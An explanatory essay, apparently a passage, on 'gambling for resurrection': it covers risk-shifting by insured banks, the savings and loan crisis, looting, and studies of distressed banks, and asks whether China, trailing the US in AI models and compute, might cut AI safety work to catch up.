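# Gambling for resurrection, and whether a state losing the AI race would do it

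## The basic idea and the questions to ask

Gambling for resurrection means taking a high-variance bet, one whose possible results spread widely around their average, because defeat is likely without it. The bet is often a bad one on average. The standard case is an insolvent lender that puts its remaining money into speculative property. A government that orders a last offensive in a war it is losing may have the same reason. The decision-maker need not be reckless. If a small defeat and a large one would leave them about equally badly off, and only a win would help, a long shot can be a sensible choice for them even if it does more harm than good overall.

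The phrase "gambling for resurrection" comes from the economics of banking, and it spread with the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations took insured deposits and lent the money out as home mortgages. Many became insolvent, but regulators let them keep operating, a practice called forbearance. People called these lenders zombies, and Popik connects the term in *Zombie Bank* with a paper the economist Edward Kane published in January 1987. The managers of a zombie hoped for its resurrection, meaning a return to solvency. The FDIC, the American deposit insurer, cites an audit that put the cost of resolving the crisis at $160.1 billion, which includes losses that didn't come from gambles. In the 1990s political scientists began applying the phrase to leaders who were losing wars.

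### A bank with nothing left to lose

Suppose a bank holds assets worth 96 and owes its depositors 100. An insurer guarantees the deposits. If the bank closes now, the insurer pays the missing 4, the depositors get their 100, and the owners get nothing.

Suppose the bank can now take an even bet that moves its assets to either 116 or 66. The average is 91, so the bet loses 5 on average, but the owners should still want it. If the assets rise to 116, they pay off the depositors and keep 16. If the assets fall to 66, they get nothing, which is what they had before. Their expected value therefore rises from 0 to 8. The insurer pays nothing after a win and 34 after a loss, so its expected loss rises from 4 to 17. Of that extra 13, 8 goes to the owners and 5 is the average loss on the bet itself.

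The owners of a healthy bank would refuse the same bet, which gains 20 or loses 30. With assets of 130, they own 30 if they do nothing. The bet would leave them with 50 or 0, an average of 25.

| Assets at the start | Owners get, no bet | Owners expect, with bet | Insurer's loss, no bet | Insurer's expected loss, with bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 27 |
| 96 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| 110 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
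| 130 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

A bank with assets of 110 is solvent, but its owners still gain from the bet. With swings of this size, they gain whenever assets start between 80 and 120, so insolvency doesn't determine whether owners benefit from gambling. At 78 they gain nothing, because even a win leaves the bank short of what it owes, and they would need a bet with larger swings.

This happens because the owners gain one for every one the assets rise above 100, but lose nothing further when the assets fall below 100. Economists call this a convex payoff. The owners in effect hold an option that the insurer pays for, so a wider spread of results is worth more to them even if the average stays the same. If the average stays at 91 but the results spread to 141 and 41, the owners' expected value rises from 8 to 20.5, while the insurer's expected loss rises from 17 to 29.5.

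The payoff has a flat part because of limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in and others bear any further losses. If owners had to cover any shortfall themselves, standing still would cost them 4 and the bet would cost them 9 on average, so they would turn it down. With limited liability, they engage in risk-shifting, which means choosing riskier projects whose gains go to them and whose losses fall on creditors or insurers.

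The owners can also gain from taking the bet however much it loses on average. If the chance of a win falls from one in two to one in ten, the bet loses 25 on average, but the owners of the 96 bank still expect to get 1.6 from it and would get nothing without it.

### The questions that decide a case

Real losers are rarely placed as neatly as these owners. Whether a particular one will gamble depends on seven questions.

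1. **Who bears the extra loss?** The bank's owners gamble because the insurer pays. An actor who must absorb the whole loss has to care about the average again.

2. **Can anyone stop the gamble?** A regulator can close a bank and a lender can call in a loan, provided they notice in time. Without such a power, the party that stands to pay can only watch.

3. **What does defeat cost the person who decides?** Banks, firms and states do not choose anything; managers and rulers do. A war leader who expects prison after any defeat, narrow or crushing, has the bank owners' flat payoff even if the country does not. One who could retire in comfort after a modest defeat has something to protect.

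4. **How far behind is the loser?** The table gives a first warning against assuming that risk-taking simply grows with distance. The owners at 130 are too well off for this bet and the owners at 78 are too far gone for it.

5. **How bad is a safe defeat?** That is, how bad is losing without the catastrophe that the gamble might bring on? Give victory a value of 1, ruin a value of 0 and a safe defeat a value of *d*. Take an actor certain to lose otherwise, and a bet that wins with probability *p* and ends in ruin the rest of the time. The bet is worth taking only if *p* is greater than *d*. For the bank's owners *d* is zero, so any chance will do. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3, the actor needs better than a 30% chance.

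6. **Does a risky option that works exist?** A bank can buy speculative assets in an afternoon. An army may have no offensive left in it. Some dangerous choices add ways to fail and no way to win, and a loser who understands that has no use for them.

7. **What else could the loser do?** A weak bank can look for new capital or a buyer, and a losing government can ask for terms. The gamble has to beat these as well as beat standing still.

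The answers matter in combination. If no risky option works, or if someone else can and will block it, there will be no gamble, however strong the motive. The owners' motive in the example is so strong only because they bear none of the extra loss, standing still is worth nothing to them, and the bet is available.

### The United States, China and the race in AI

The same questions apply to a state that is behind in artificial intelligence. Today the United States is the leader and China is the main laggard.

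People disagree about what the United States and China are racing for. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a belief among American planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are aiming to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI (Chan 2026). If Chan is right, coming second to AGI would hurt Beijing less than the planners suppose, and Beijing would have less reason to gamble.

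The gamble people worry about most is cutting safety work, meaning the research, testing, delay and limits on use that lower the chance of an AI disaster. An AI disaster here is a catastrophe, caused by an AI system, that harms the state that built the system as well as others. The state therefore differs from the bank, whose owners are no worse off after a failed bet. Still, safety work takes time. The independent analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, guesses that American companies' more thorough testing could make their lead look about a month shorter than it is.

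Compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, is the input that the United States has tried hardest to deny China. It comes from specialised chips. CSIS says that training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 required about 25,000 of them, and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they do this by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of the H100, a chip made by the American firm Nvidia.

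Since 2022, US export controls have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's best chips, from selling advanced chips to China, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The controls also cover the machines that make such chips, according to the Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026). For years the controls had gaps. Manufacturers modified chips for the Chinese market, and CSIS puts the total at about 2.7 million, including some sold before a 2023 ban and some projected through 2025. Chinese customers could still generally rent compute in other countries legally in April 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. In November, Washington introduced new rules on access to overseas data centres, which The News International blames for delays to Chinese releases in *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model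 rollouts* (2026). Analysts disagree about whether this kind of pressure makes a state that is behind more reckless or less.

### How far behind China is in models

The capability gap is how far the laggard's AI trails the leader's, in months or in computing power. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best public American ones. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and stayed between four and 14.

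The argument intensified in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In April the US government's test centre, CAISI (2026), had found another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios ran a story headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that the gap was now closer to weeks than months.

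Much of this disagreement arises because people use different tests. scaling01 measured Kimi K3 on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The second figure is the better guide to general ability, because Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included none for cyberattack, biology or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 also did poorly on a hard mathematics test that Epoch ran.

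Kimi K3 clearly trailed the best American models in cyber capabilities, which matter a good deal to a military planner. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models got to step 28.5. In 41 tasks that asked for a working exploit of browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), takes this to mean a lag of about six months in cyber, though the published assessment gives no figure in months. He estimates the overall lag at six to eight months.

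All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. The time a laggard will need to reach the leader's current position matters more to its decision whether to gamble, and that can be longer. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had launched in April, until around March 2027, a gap of 11 months. Public comparisons also leave out anything the American companies have built but not released, and Froman notes that the leading ones are keeping their most advanced models from the public.

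China's AI gap with the US has shrunk faster when measured as a percentage difference in performance than when measured in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the year before, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But a difference in scores can shrink just because both sides are nearing the top of a test, and it can't be converted into months.

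The latest news suggests the opposite. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). American companies are also blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that the result could be a lag of up to nine months, though this has not yet been confirmed.

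### How far behind China is in chips

The gap in compute is much wider, at roughly seven to one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate, dated October 27, 2026, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other ratios range from about three to one upward, mostly because they are based on different measures. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, but this understates the American lead in computing power because American chips are more powerful. AI Futures Project estimated the two countries' shares at 75% and 15% for 2024, or five to one. China's share is smaller still when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end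 of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

Nobody outside China knows its total computing capacity well. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on that capacity as a lower bound. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips through 2025, about a third of all China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting chips by location or by owner misses those that Chinese firms rent abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

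China can be only months behind with perhaps a seventh of the compute partly because it can concentrate its chips and partly because it draws on American technology. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match an American training run. It judged that China could already match the largest run of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets out of the United States through smuggling, distillation and espionage. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American sources, the gap depends on American decisions and could widen quickly.

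Whether a Chinese ruler would gamble depends more on how large the ruler believes the gap is than on its true size, since nobody takes a desperate bet to escape a defeat they do not expect. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the country's top models trailed by around 3%, the smallest gap on record. A ruler who believes that figure has little reason to gamble. Epoch's projection for Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, suggests instead that China is far behind. It puts Huawei's output of compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips.

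## Who bears the loss in an insured bank

Owners of any indebted firm have some reason to take risks at their lenders' expense, and lenders usually find ways to protect themselves. Insured depositors have no reason to protect themselves, which makes the insured bank the clearest case of gambling for resurrection, both in theory and in the history of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s.

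### Why debt makes owners prefer risk

The general argument predates the crisis. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers an owner choosing between two projects that are worth the same today, one of which has a much wider spread of possible results. An owner who funds the project entirely with their own money has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose the owner sells bonds, which promise their holders a fixed sum, and then picks the project. The bondholders get the fixed sum if the project does well and whatever remains if it does badly. A wider spread of results hurts them, because the bad results get worse and the good ones bring them nothing extra. Since the two projects are worth the same in total, the owner gains what the bondholders lose, and will therefore pick the riskier one. The owner would pick it even if it were worth somewhat less than the safer one, as long as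 the bondholders lost more than the difference.

But if bondholders expect the owner to choose the riskier project, they pay less for the bonds, so the owner bears the cost of the expected risk-shifting. An honest owner therefore wants to reassure them by pledging collateral, opening the books or accepting covenants (contract terms that restrict what the firm may do). Risk-shifting happens on a large scale only when lenders can't protect themselves or have no reason to.

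Insured depositors have no reason to watch what their bank does with their money, because the insurer will repay them whatever happens. That leaves the insurer to watch the bank. In the 1980s, the insurer of the savings and loans charged premiums that didn't rise with risk, so a reckless lender paid no more for insurance than a careful one.

### Deposit insurance as a put option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, valued a deposit guarantee as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. The holder uses it only when the market price is lower. The owners of an insured bank are in that position. If the bank's assets fall short of its deposits, they can walk away, and the insurer in effect buys the assets for the full amount of the deposits.

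Let *A* be the value of the assets when the deposits fall due, and *D* the amount the bank owes its depositors. The option then pays

max(*D* − *A*, 0),

which is the shortfall if there is one and nothing otherwise. The owners receive max(*A* − *D*, 0), and simple algebra splits that into two parts:

max(*A* − *D*, 0) = (*A* − *D*) + max(*D* − *A*, 0).

The first part, *A* − *D*, is what the owners would have if they had to cover every loss themselves. The second part, the put option, therefore accounts for the whole difference between a bank's owners and people who bear their own losses.

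To find what the option is worth before anyone knows how the assets will turn out, Merton used the standard formula for pricing options, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. Leaving out interest, and writing *A*₀ for the value of the assets today, the guarantee is worth

*D* × N(−*d*₂) − *A*₀ × N(−*d*₁),

where *d*₁ = [ln(*A*₀/*D*) + σ²*T*/2] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*. Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, *T* is the time in years until the deposits fall due, and σ is the volatility of the assets. Volatility measures variance on a yearly scale: at a volatility of 10%, the assets end the year within about 10% of where they began roughly two times in three.

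The table applies the formula to a bank with deposits of 100 and a term of one year.

| Assets today | Guarantee worth at 5% volatility | At 10% | At 20% | Owners' gain from moving from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 0.9 |
| 96 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 110 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 130 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Higher volatility makes the guarantee worth more, just as a wider spread did with the even bets. The guarantee is also worth more when the bank has less capital (its assets minus its debts), because a smaller fall in the value of its assets can then cause a shortfall.

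The last column matters most for predicting what owners will do, and it follows the pattern of the two-outcome example. The motive to gamble is strongest when the bank is just solvent or just insolvent. It is weak at 78, even though that bank has by far the most valuable guarantee.

The same reasoning applies beyond banks, because any outsider who promises to cover a shortfall has written a put option. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

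### From insolvency to forbearance

The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* traces the first wave of insolvencies to interest rates. In 1980 about 4,000 federally insured savings and loans, or thrifts, held $604 billion in assets, mostly home mortgages. A typical mortgage paid a fixed rate for decades, while depositors could demand the going rate. When interest rates rose sharply, thrifts had to pay depositors more while still collecting the old, low rates on their mortgages. The industry earned $0.8 billion in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982.

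By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with about a third of the industry's assets were insolvent, not counting intangible assets. They had become insolvent mostly by making long-term, fixed-rate loans, as American housing policy encouraged, and not by making desperate bets.

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion. Many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and didn't want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts.

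So regulators practised forbearance and changed the rules to allow it. Between 1980 and 1982 they cut the capital a thrift needed from 5% to 3% of its insured accounts. They let thrifts spread some losses over ten years. A thrift that took over an insolvent one could count the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over up to 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital the industry reported to its regulators.

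Forbearance was a similar bet. The insurer couldn't pay for closures, officials didn't want to ask for the money, and a fall in interest rates might have spared them the expense. The bet partly worked, since rates fell and many traditional thrifts returned to profit in 1983. But thrifts holding 35% of the industry's assets were still insolvent on the strict measure, and regulators let them grow along with the rest.

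### New powers, new deposits and the losses

Forbearance kept insolvent thrifts open, but a thrift that could only make home loans had few ways to gamble. In 1980 and 1982, Congress passed two laws that let thrifts lend to developers to buy land and build on it, and lend the full appraised value of a project. California and some other states went further. From January 1983, California let the thrifts it chartered invest in real estate without limit.

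The same laws made it easier for thrifts to raise money. The 1980 act raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and the two acts together removed the ceilings on the interest that thrifts could pay. A thrift could now grow just by offering a slightly better rate, because brokers would bring in deposits from all over the country. More than $120 billion of net new money flowed into thrifts in 1983 and 1984. From the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, their assets grew by 56%, more than twice as fast as those of banks.

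Empire Savings and Loan, of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. Like other Texas thrifts, it paid about one percentage point more interest on large deposits than commercial banks did. When Empire failed in March 1984, these deposits made up more than 90% of what it owed.

The FDIC judges that high-risk loans to property developers were probably the main cause of thrift failures after 1982. Thrifts also made less conventional investments in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms. Mortgage loans fell from 78% of thrift assets in 1981 to 56% by 1986.

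Thrift supervisors were few and poorly paid. Until 1984 the thrift regulator generally had no more than five enforcement lawyers. When it moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, examinations in that region fell by a third, just as Texas thrifts were growing fastest. Regulators who tried to crack down in 1984 met bitter opposition from the industry, the administration and important members of Congress.

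Property values then fell in the overbuilt markets, first in the Southwest. The FSLIC was insolvent by the end of 1986, and the industry fought efforts to refill its fund, so it could not afford the closures that would have limited its losses. Thrifts lost $7.8 billion in 1987, $13.4 billion in 1988 and $17.6 billion in 1989, the year Congress finally paid for a full clean-up.

GAO's *Resolution Trust Corporation’s 1995 and 1994 Financial Statements* (1996), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, put the total cost at $160.1 billion. When the clean-up was nearly complete, Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC (2000) revised the estimate to $152.9 billion for the 1,043 thrifts that failed between 1986 and 1995. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of that. The thrift industry paid the other $29.1 billion, much of it through insurance premiums, so careful thrifts helped pay for the losses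 of careless ones.

Mutual savings banks in the United States provide something close to a comparison. They held mortgages similar to those of the savings and loans and suffered from the same interest rates, but their insurer was the FDIC rather than the FSLIC. The FDIC could afford to close the worst of them. It also practised some forbearance, but it limited what weak savings banks could do and didn't encourage them to grow. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, estimate that rescuing them cost about $7 billion from 1981 to 1986. Scaled up to the size of the savings and loan industry, that would be about $28 billion.

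The comparison suggests that forbearance alone needn't be ruinous. The weak savings banks had the same incentive as the weak thrifts to gamble with the insurer's money, but their regulator kept them from doing so, and their mortgages recovered their value when interest rates fell. Some later failed after making bad investments, but those failures cost far less than the thrifts' did.

### How much of the loss came from gambling

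The sequence fits the theory well, but it doesn't prove that insolvent thrifts caused most of the damage by betting on recovery. Many of the fastest-growing thrifts were not old ones in trouble. Regulators granted nearly 500 new charters between 1980 and 1986, and the new owners included property developers and dentists. Someone who opens a new thrift has no earlier losses to recover.

Founders of new thrifts had almost the same incentive to gamble as owners of insolvent ones. Under the relaxed rules, a founder could put in $2 million and hold $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year. With capital of 0.15% of assets, a new thrift was almost exactly on the line between solvency and insolvency, where extra risk is worth most to its owners. Some of the risk-taking that looks like desperation was therefore ordinary greed by owners with very little of their own money at stake.

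A better test would compare weak thrifts with strong ones. The FDIC describes a study by Brewer and Mondschean that did this for deposit rates between 1987 and 1991. They found that the rate a thrift paid, even on fully insured deposits, was related to its capital and riskiness. Fully insured depositors don't need extra interest to make up for a thrift's weakness, so the FDIC interprets the higher rates as insolvent thrifts bidding for money to gamble with. But an insolvent thrift may also bid for deposits to pay its bills and stay open, so the rates are stronger evidence that weak thrifts wanted money than of how they used it.

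More direct evidence comes from thrifts' investments, but it groups thrifts by growth rather than by solvency. Commercial mortgages and land loans rose from 7.4% of the industry's assets in 1982 to 12.1% in 1985. At thrifts growing by more than 50% a year, the share had already reached 16.6% by June 1984. Fast growers took more of the risk that later went wrong, but some were insolvent and some were not, so the figures don't show how much insolvency contributed. Tests on later samples of distressed banks come closer to measuring that.

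Shareholders owned some thrifts, and depositors legally owned the others, which were called mutuals. A mutual's managers couldn't easily profit from a successful bet, and they could lose their jobs if it failed. Benjamin Esty, whom Akerlof and Romer cite, found that 26.8% of the shareholder-owned thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1% of the mutuals. Akerlof and Romer estimate that if every thrift had cost as much per dollar of assets as the mutuals did, the clean-up would have cost just under $60 billion in 1993 money, instead of about $140 billion.

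The gap is large enough to suggest that the owners' potential gains mattered a great deal. But it isn't a clean measure of gambling, because the two groups also behaved differently in other ways. Shareholder-owned thrifts more than quadrupled their assets between 1982 and 1987, while the mutuals hardly grew. People with aims other than gambling also find a shareholder-owned thrift useful.

### Looting as a rival explanation

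Akerlof and Romer argue that many owners took money out of their thrifts and left the insurer with the losses, rather than betting on recovery. They call this looting. Suppose a thrift is worth *V* to its owners if they run it well, and *M* is the most they could extract from it now through dividends, high salaries and deals with their own companies, after allowing for the risk of prosecution. The owners run the thrift properly if *M* is less than *V*, but if *M* is greater, they take *M* and let the thrift fail, even if it was healthy when they started.

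The amount the owners could take out depended on the profits and capital that the thrift reported, and the new accounting rules allowed both to be fictitious. In an FDIC example, a developer asks to borrow $1 million for two years. The thrift charges a fee of $40,000 and interest of $240,000, adds both to the loan, and pays itself out of the money it has just lent. It reports healthy income although the borrower has paid nothing. The owners can draw on that income for years before the loan goes bad.

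An owner who gambles wants the project to succeed and the thrift to survive, while a looter has already been paid and doesn't care. Looting therefore doesn't require high variance, and even a project that is certain to fail will do if it looks profitable for long enough. Akerlof and Romer write that risky bets were "only for the timid" when owners could make a sure profit with little risk of prosecution.

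Loan files are the best place to look for the difference. A gambler has reason to check borrowers, keep records and hold down costs, because waste reduces the winnings if the bet pays off. Akerlof and Romer describe thrifts that didn't even have borrowers fill in applications. FCA, a rapidly growing California thrift, reportedly lent to any developer who would pay 20% interest plus fees, a policy that the industry knew would attract projects bound to default. At Empire, owners and developers sold land to one another at ever higher prices to justify inflated appraisals, and the thrift eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who could bring in another "developer". It's hard to see how loans like these could have saved the lender, even with good luck.

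Payments to insiders are weaker evidence of looting, because a gambler would also rather take cash now than leave it for the insurer to take after a loss. An owner who draws a large dividend may still be hoping for a win. Failure rates and total losses do little to distinguish looting from gambling, since both can leave a thrift deeply insolvent. Esty's comparison does little to distinguish them either, because a concentrated owner can loot more easily and also gamble more profitably.

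Looting was real and expensive, but how common it was remains uncertain, and the evidence doesn't show that it outweighed gambling and incompetence. Akerlof and Romer add up the cost of the thrifts that investigators suspected of fraud and get $54 billion, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. The figure includes everything those thrifts lost, even any losses from honest bets or left over from the 1970s, but excludes looting that nobody detected. Their examples come largely from legal proceedings, where the worst cases tend to turn up. The FDIC thinks that most thrifts were not riddled with fraud, and that many of their managers didn't know how to lend to developers.

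The distinction between gambling and looting matters for prediction because gamblers and looters respond to different incentives. Better prospects without the bet might persuade a gambler to hold back, but they would do little to change a looter's mind unless running the bank honestly became worth more to the owner than the loot. Officials who empty the treasury as their government collapses may do enormous damage, but they are looting rather than trying to win.

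### What to check in other cases

The thrifts are a good guide to another case only if outsiders there bear most of what a failed gamble adds to the loss. It also matters whether those outsiders can charge for the risk or refuse it. The bondholders in Jensen and Meckling's account can do both, whereas most American taxpayers in 1983 didn't know they had taken on the thrifts' risk.

It also matters whether the actor can still raise money. Fresh deposits kept the thrifts open, and they also let owners whose thrifts were too insolvent to be saved by one bet take a bigger one. The bank with assets of 78 and debts of 100, for example, can't be saved by a bet with even odds of gaining 20 or losing 30. But if it takes in another 100 of insured deposits and doubles the bet, a win leaves it with assets of 218 against debts of 200. Its owners then have an even chance of getting 18, while the insurer's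 expected loss rises from 22 to 41.

Cutting off the money can prevent a gamble even when the motive remains. After Empire failed, the regulator barred thrifts with too little capital from growing faster than the interest they credited to existing deposits, and required the others to seek approval to grow by more than 25% a year. Growth in the industry's assets fell from nearly 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985. A government's counterpart to insured deposits is whatever it can still borrow, tax or conscript. A ruler who can no longer do any of these may badly want a last gamble but lack the means to take it.

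## How often failing banks and firms gamble

American commercial banks close to failure have mostly cut their risks, even though deposit insurance and having little left to lose gave their owners a strong reason to gamble. Most studies of firms close to bankruptcy find the same pattern. But researchers have also found some banks and firms that did gamble, and predicting a gamble requires knowing how these differed from the rest.

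### What distressed banks do

*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) covers the American commercial banks that filed regulatory reports in two ten-year periods, each of which included a banking crisis. There were 15,915 banks in the sample from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. The data leave out savings and loans, so the results don't show how those lenders behaved.

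In the study, a bank counted as distressed in a given quarter if both its capital ratio (capital as a share of assets) and its Z-score were in the bottom tenth of its period's sample. The Z-score is the bank's average return on assets plus its capital ratio, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. It measures how many standard deviations returns would have to fall before losses used up the capital. About 2% of all banks failed within three years, but distressed banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than others.

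On average, distressed banks still had capital of 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. For a bank that owes 100, a ratio of 4.3% means assets of about 104.5, which is close to where the owners in the earlier example gained most from their bet. If that incentive determined how banks behave, these banks would have gambled.

The table gives the changes at distressed banks over the next year, compared with other banks at the same time.

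| | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio | +0.8 points | +0.8 points, but less in the crisis |
| Total assets | −8.3% | about the same, but −10.2% in the crisis |
| Deposits | −9.3% | about the same, but a further −3.4% in the crisis |
| Interest rate paid on deposits | −0.026 points | about the same |
| Common stock | +1.9% | +2.7%, but no new issues in the crisis |
| Dividends | −25.5% | −30.5% |

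Owners who wanted to gamble would instead have offered higher rates to attract deposits, paid themselves dividends while they could, and put in no new money, since new capital in a weak bank mostly protects the depositors and their insurer. Distressed banks were also losing about 7% of their capital every quarter, so without action their capital ratios would have fallen. The cut in deposit rates was tiny, but weak thrifts had been offering higher rates than strong ones, and distressed commercial banks on average were not.

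Their assets also seem to have become safer. In the first period, the average distressed bank's Z-score more than doubled within a year. Earnings became steadier in both periods, and lending to the banks' own executives fell. The Z-scores are weaker evidence than the rest, because a bank chosen for its terrible year will usually have a calmer one next, whatever its managers do. But chance doesn't explain the branch closures and dividend cuts.

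Some banks may also have gambled, lost and failed within the year, which would have dropped them from the data. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the test over a single quarter, when few banks have time to fail, and got similar results. They also looked separately at banks that later failed. Most had been shrinking even faster than other distressed banks, but their capital ratios still fell because nothing they did to save themselves fully offset their losses.

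Distressed banks reduced their risk less during the financial crisis. From 2009 to 2011, their capital ratios rose by about 0.3 points without government capital and by 0.8 points with it.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 95 of 100 distressed banks shrink by 10% and the other five grow by 50%. A researcher would correctly report that distressed banks shrink by 7% on average, but the insurer could still suffer most of its losses at the five that grew. Averages of this kind also weight every bank equally, so a small bank that shrinks can cancel out a big one that grows.

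The data contain some hints of such a minority. In the first period, banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived. As with the thrifts, the higher rates could reflect gambling or just a need for cash. Ben-David and colleagues themselves think it likely that some distressed banks took more risk.

A bank can also take risks that its reports don't show, as thrifts did when they lent to developers. A commercial bank could therefore have shrunk while moving its remaining assets into worse loans, but the typical one probably didn't, because it would have had to keep the risk out of several different measures and hide it from its trading partners.

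Ben-David and colleagues review other studies, which disagree about how common gambling is. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that American banks whose share prices had slumped tended to move into riskier assets. Baldursson and Portes found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own shareholders and other big borrowers after markets turned down in 2007. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had collapsed. About a third recovered, and those were the ones that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers, so for many of these banks gambling wasn't the best way to recover.

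A distressed bank will probably reduce its risks, but this is less likely if it is growing fast or offering high interest rates to attract funds.

### The hedges of 2022

Silicon Valley Bank is the best recent candidate for a gamble. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, and the assets of American banks lost about $2.2 trillion. Banks can protect themselves with hedges, contracts that gain value when rates rise. *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) collected what publicly traded banks had disclosed about their hedges.

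At the end of 2021, Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its securities against rising interest rates. A year later it had hedged 0.4%. The hedges had gained value, so the bank could book a profit by selling them, but without them each further percentage-point rise in rates would cost it about 5.6% of the value of its assets, up from 3.7%. Shareholders would have gained if rates had fallen, but rates kept rising, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed in March 2023.

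More than a quarter of the banks that reported hedges cut them during 2022. Banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which depositors are quickest to withdraw, were more likely to do so. Jiang and colleagues call this "reminiscent of classic gambling for resurrection". The cuts don't show up in the average share of assets hedged, which rose over the year from 5.4% to 6.5% among the 98 banks that disclosed their hedges.

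It is less clear whether the banks that sold hedges meant to gamble. In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, a later version of the research, Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) only "speculate" that some did. They found that weak banks were hiding losses. Across 2021 and 2022, banks moved nearly $1 trillion of bonds into an accounting category called held-to-maturity, in which a fall in market value doesn't reduce reported capital. That kept an estimated $175 billion of losses off their books. Only 1% of banks with few uninsured deposits did this, compared with more than 10% of those that got over half their funding from uninsured deposits.

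The accounting rules may also explain why banks did so little to reduce their risks. *Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2025) uses data on individual bonds at banks with at least $100 billion in assets. These banks cut their bond purchases from about 20% of the portfolio per quarter in 2021 to 3–4% over most of 2022 and 2023, and the bonds they did buy had less interest-rate risk, so the banks were probably not trying to take more risk.

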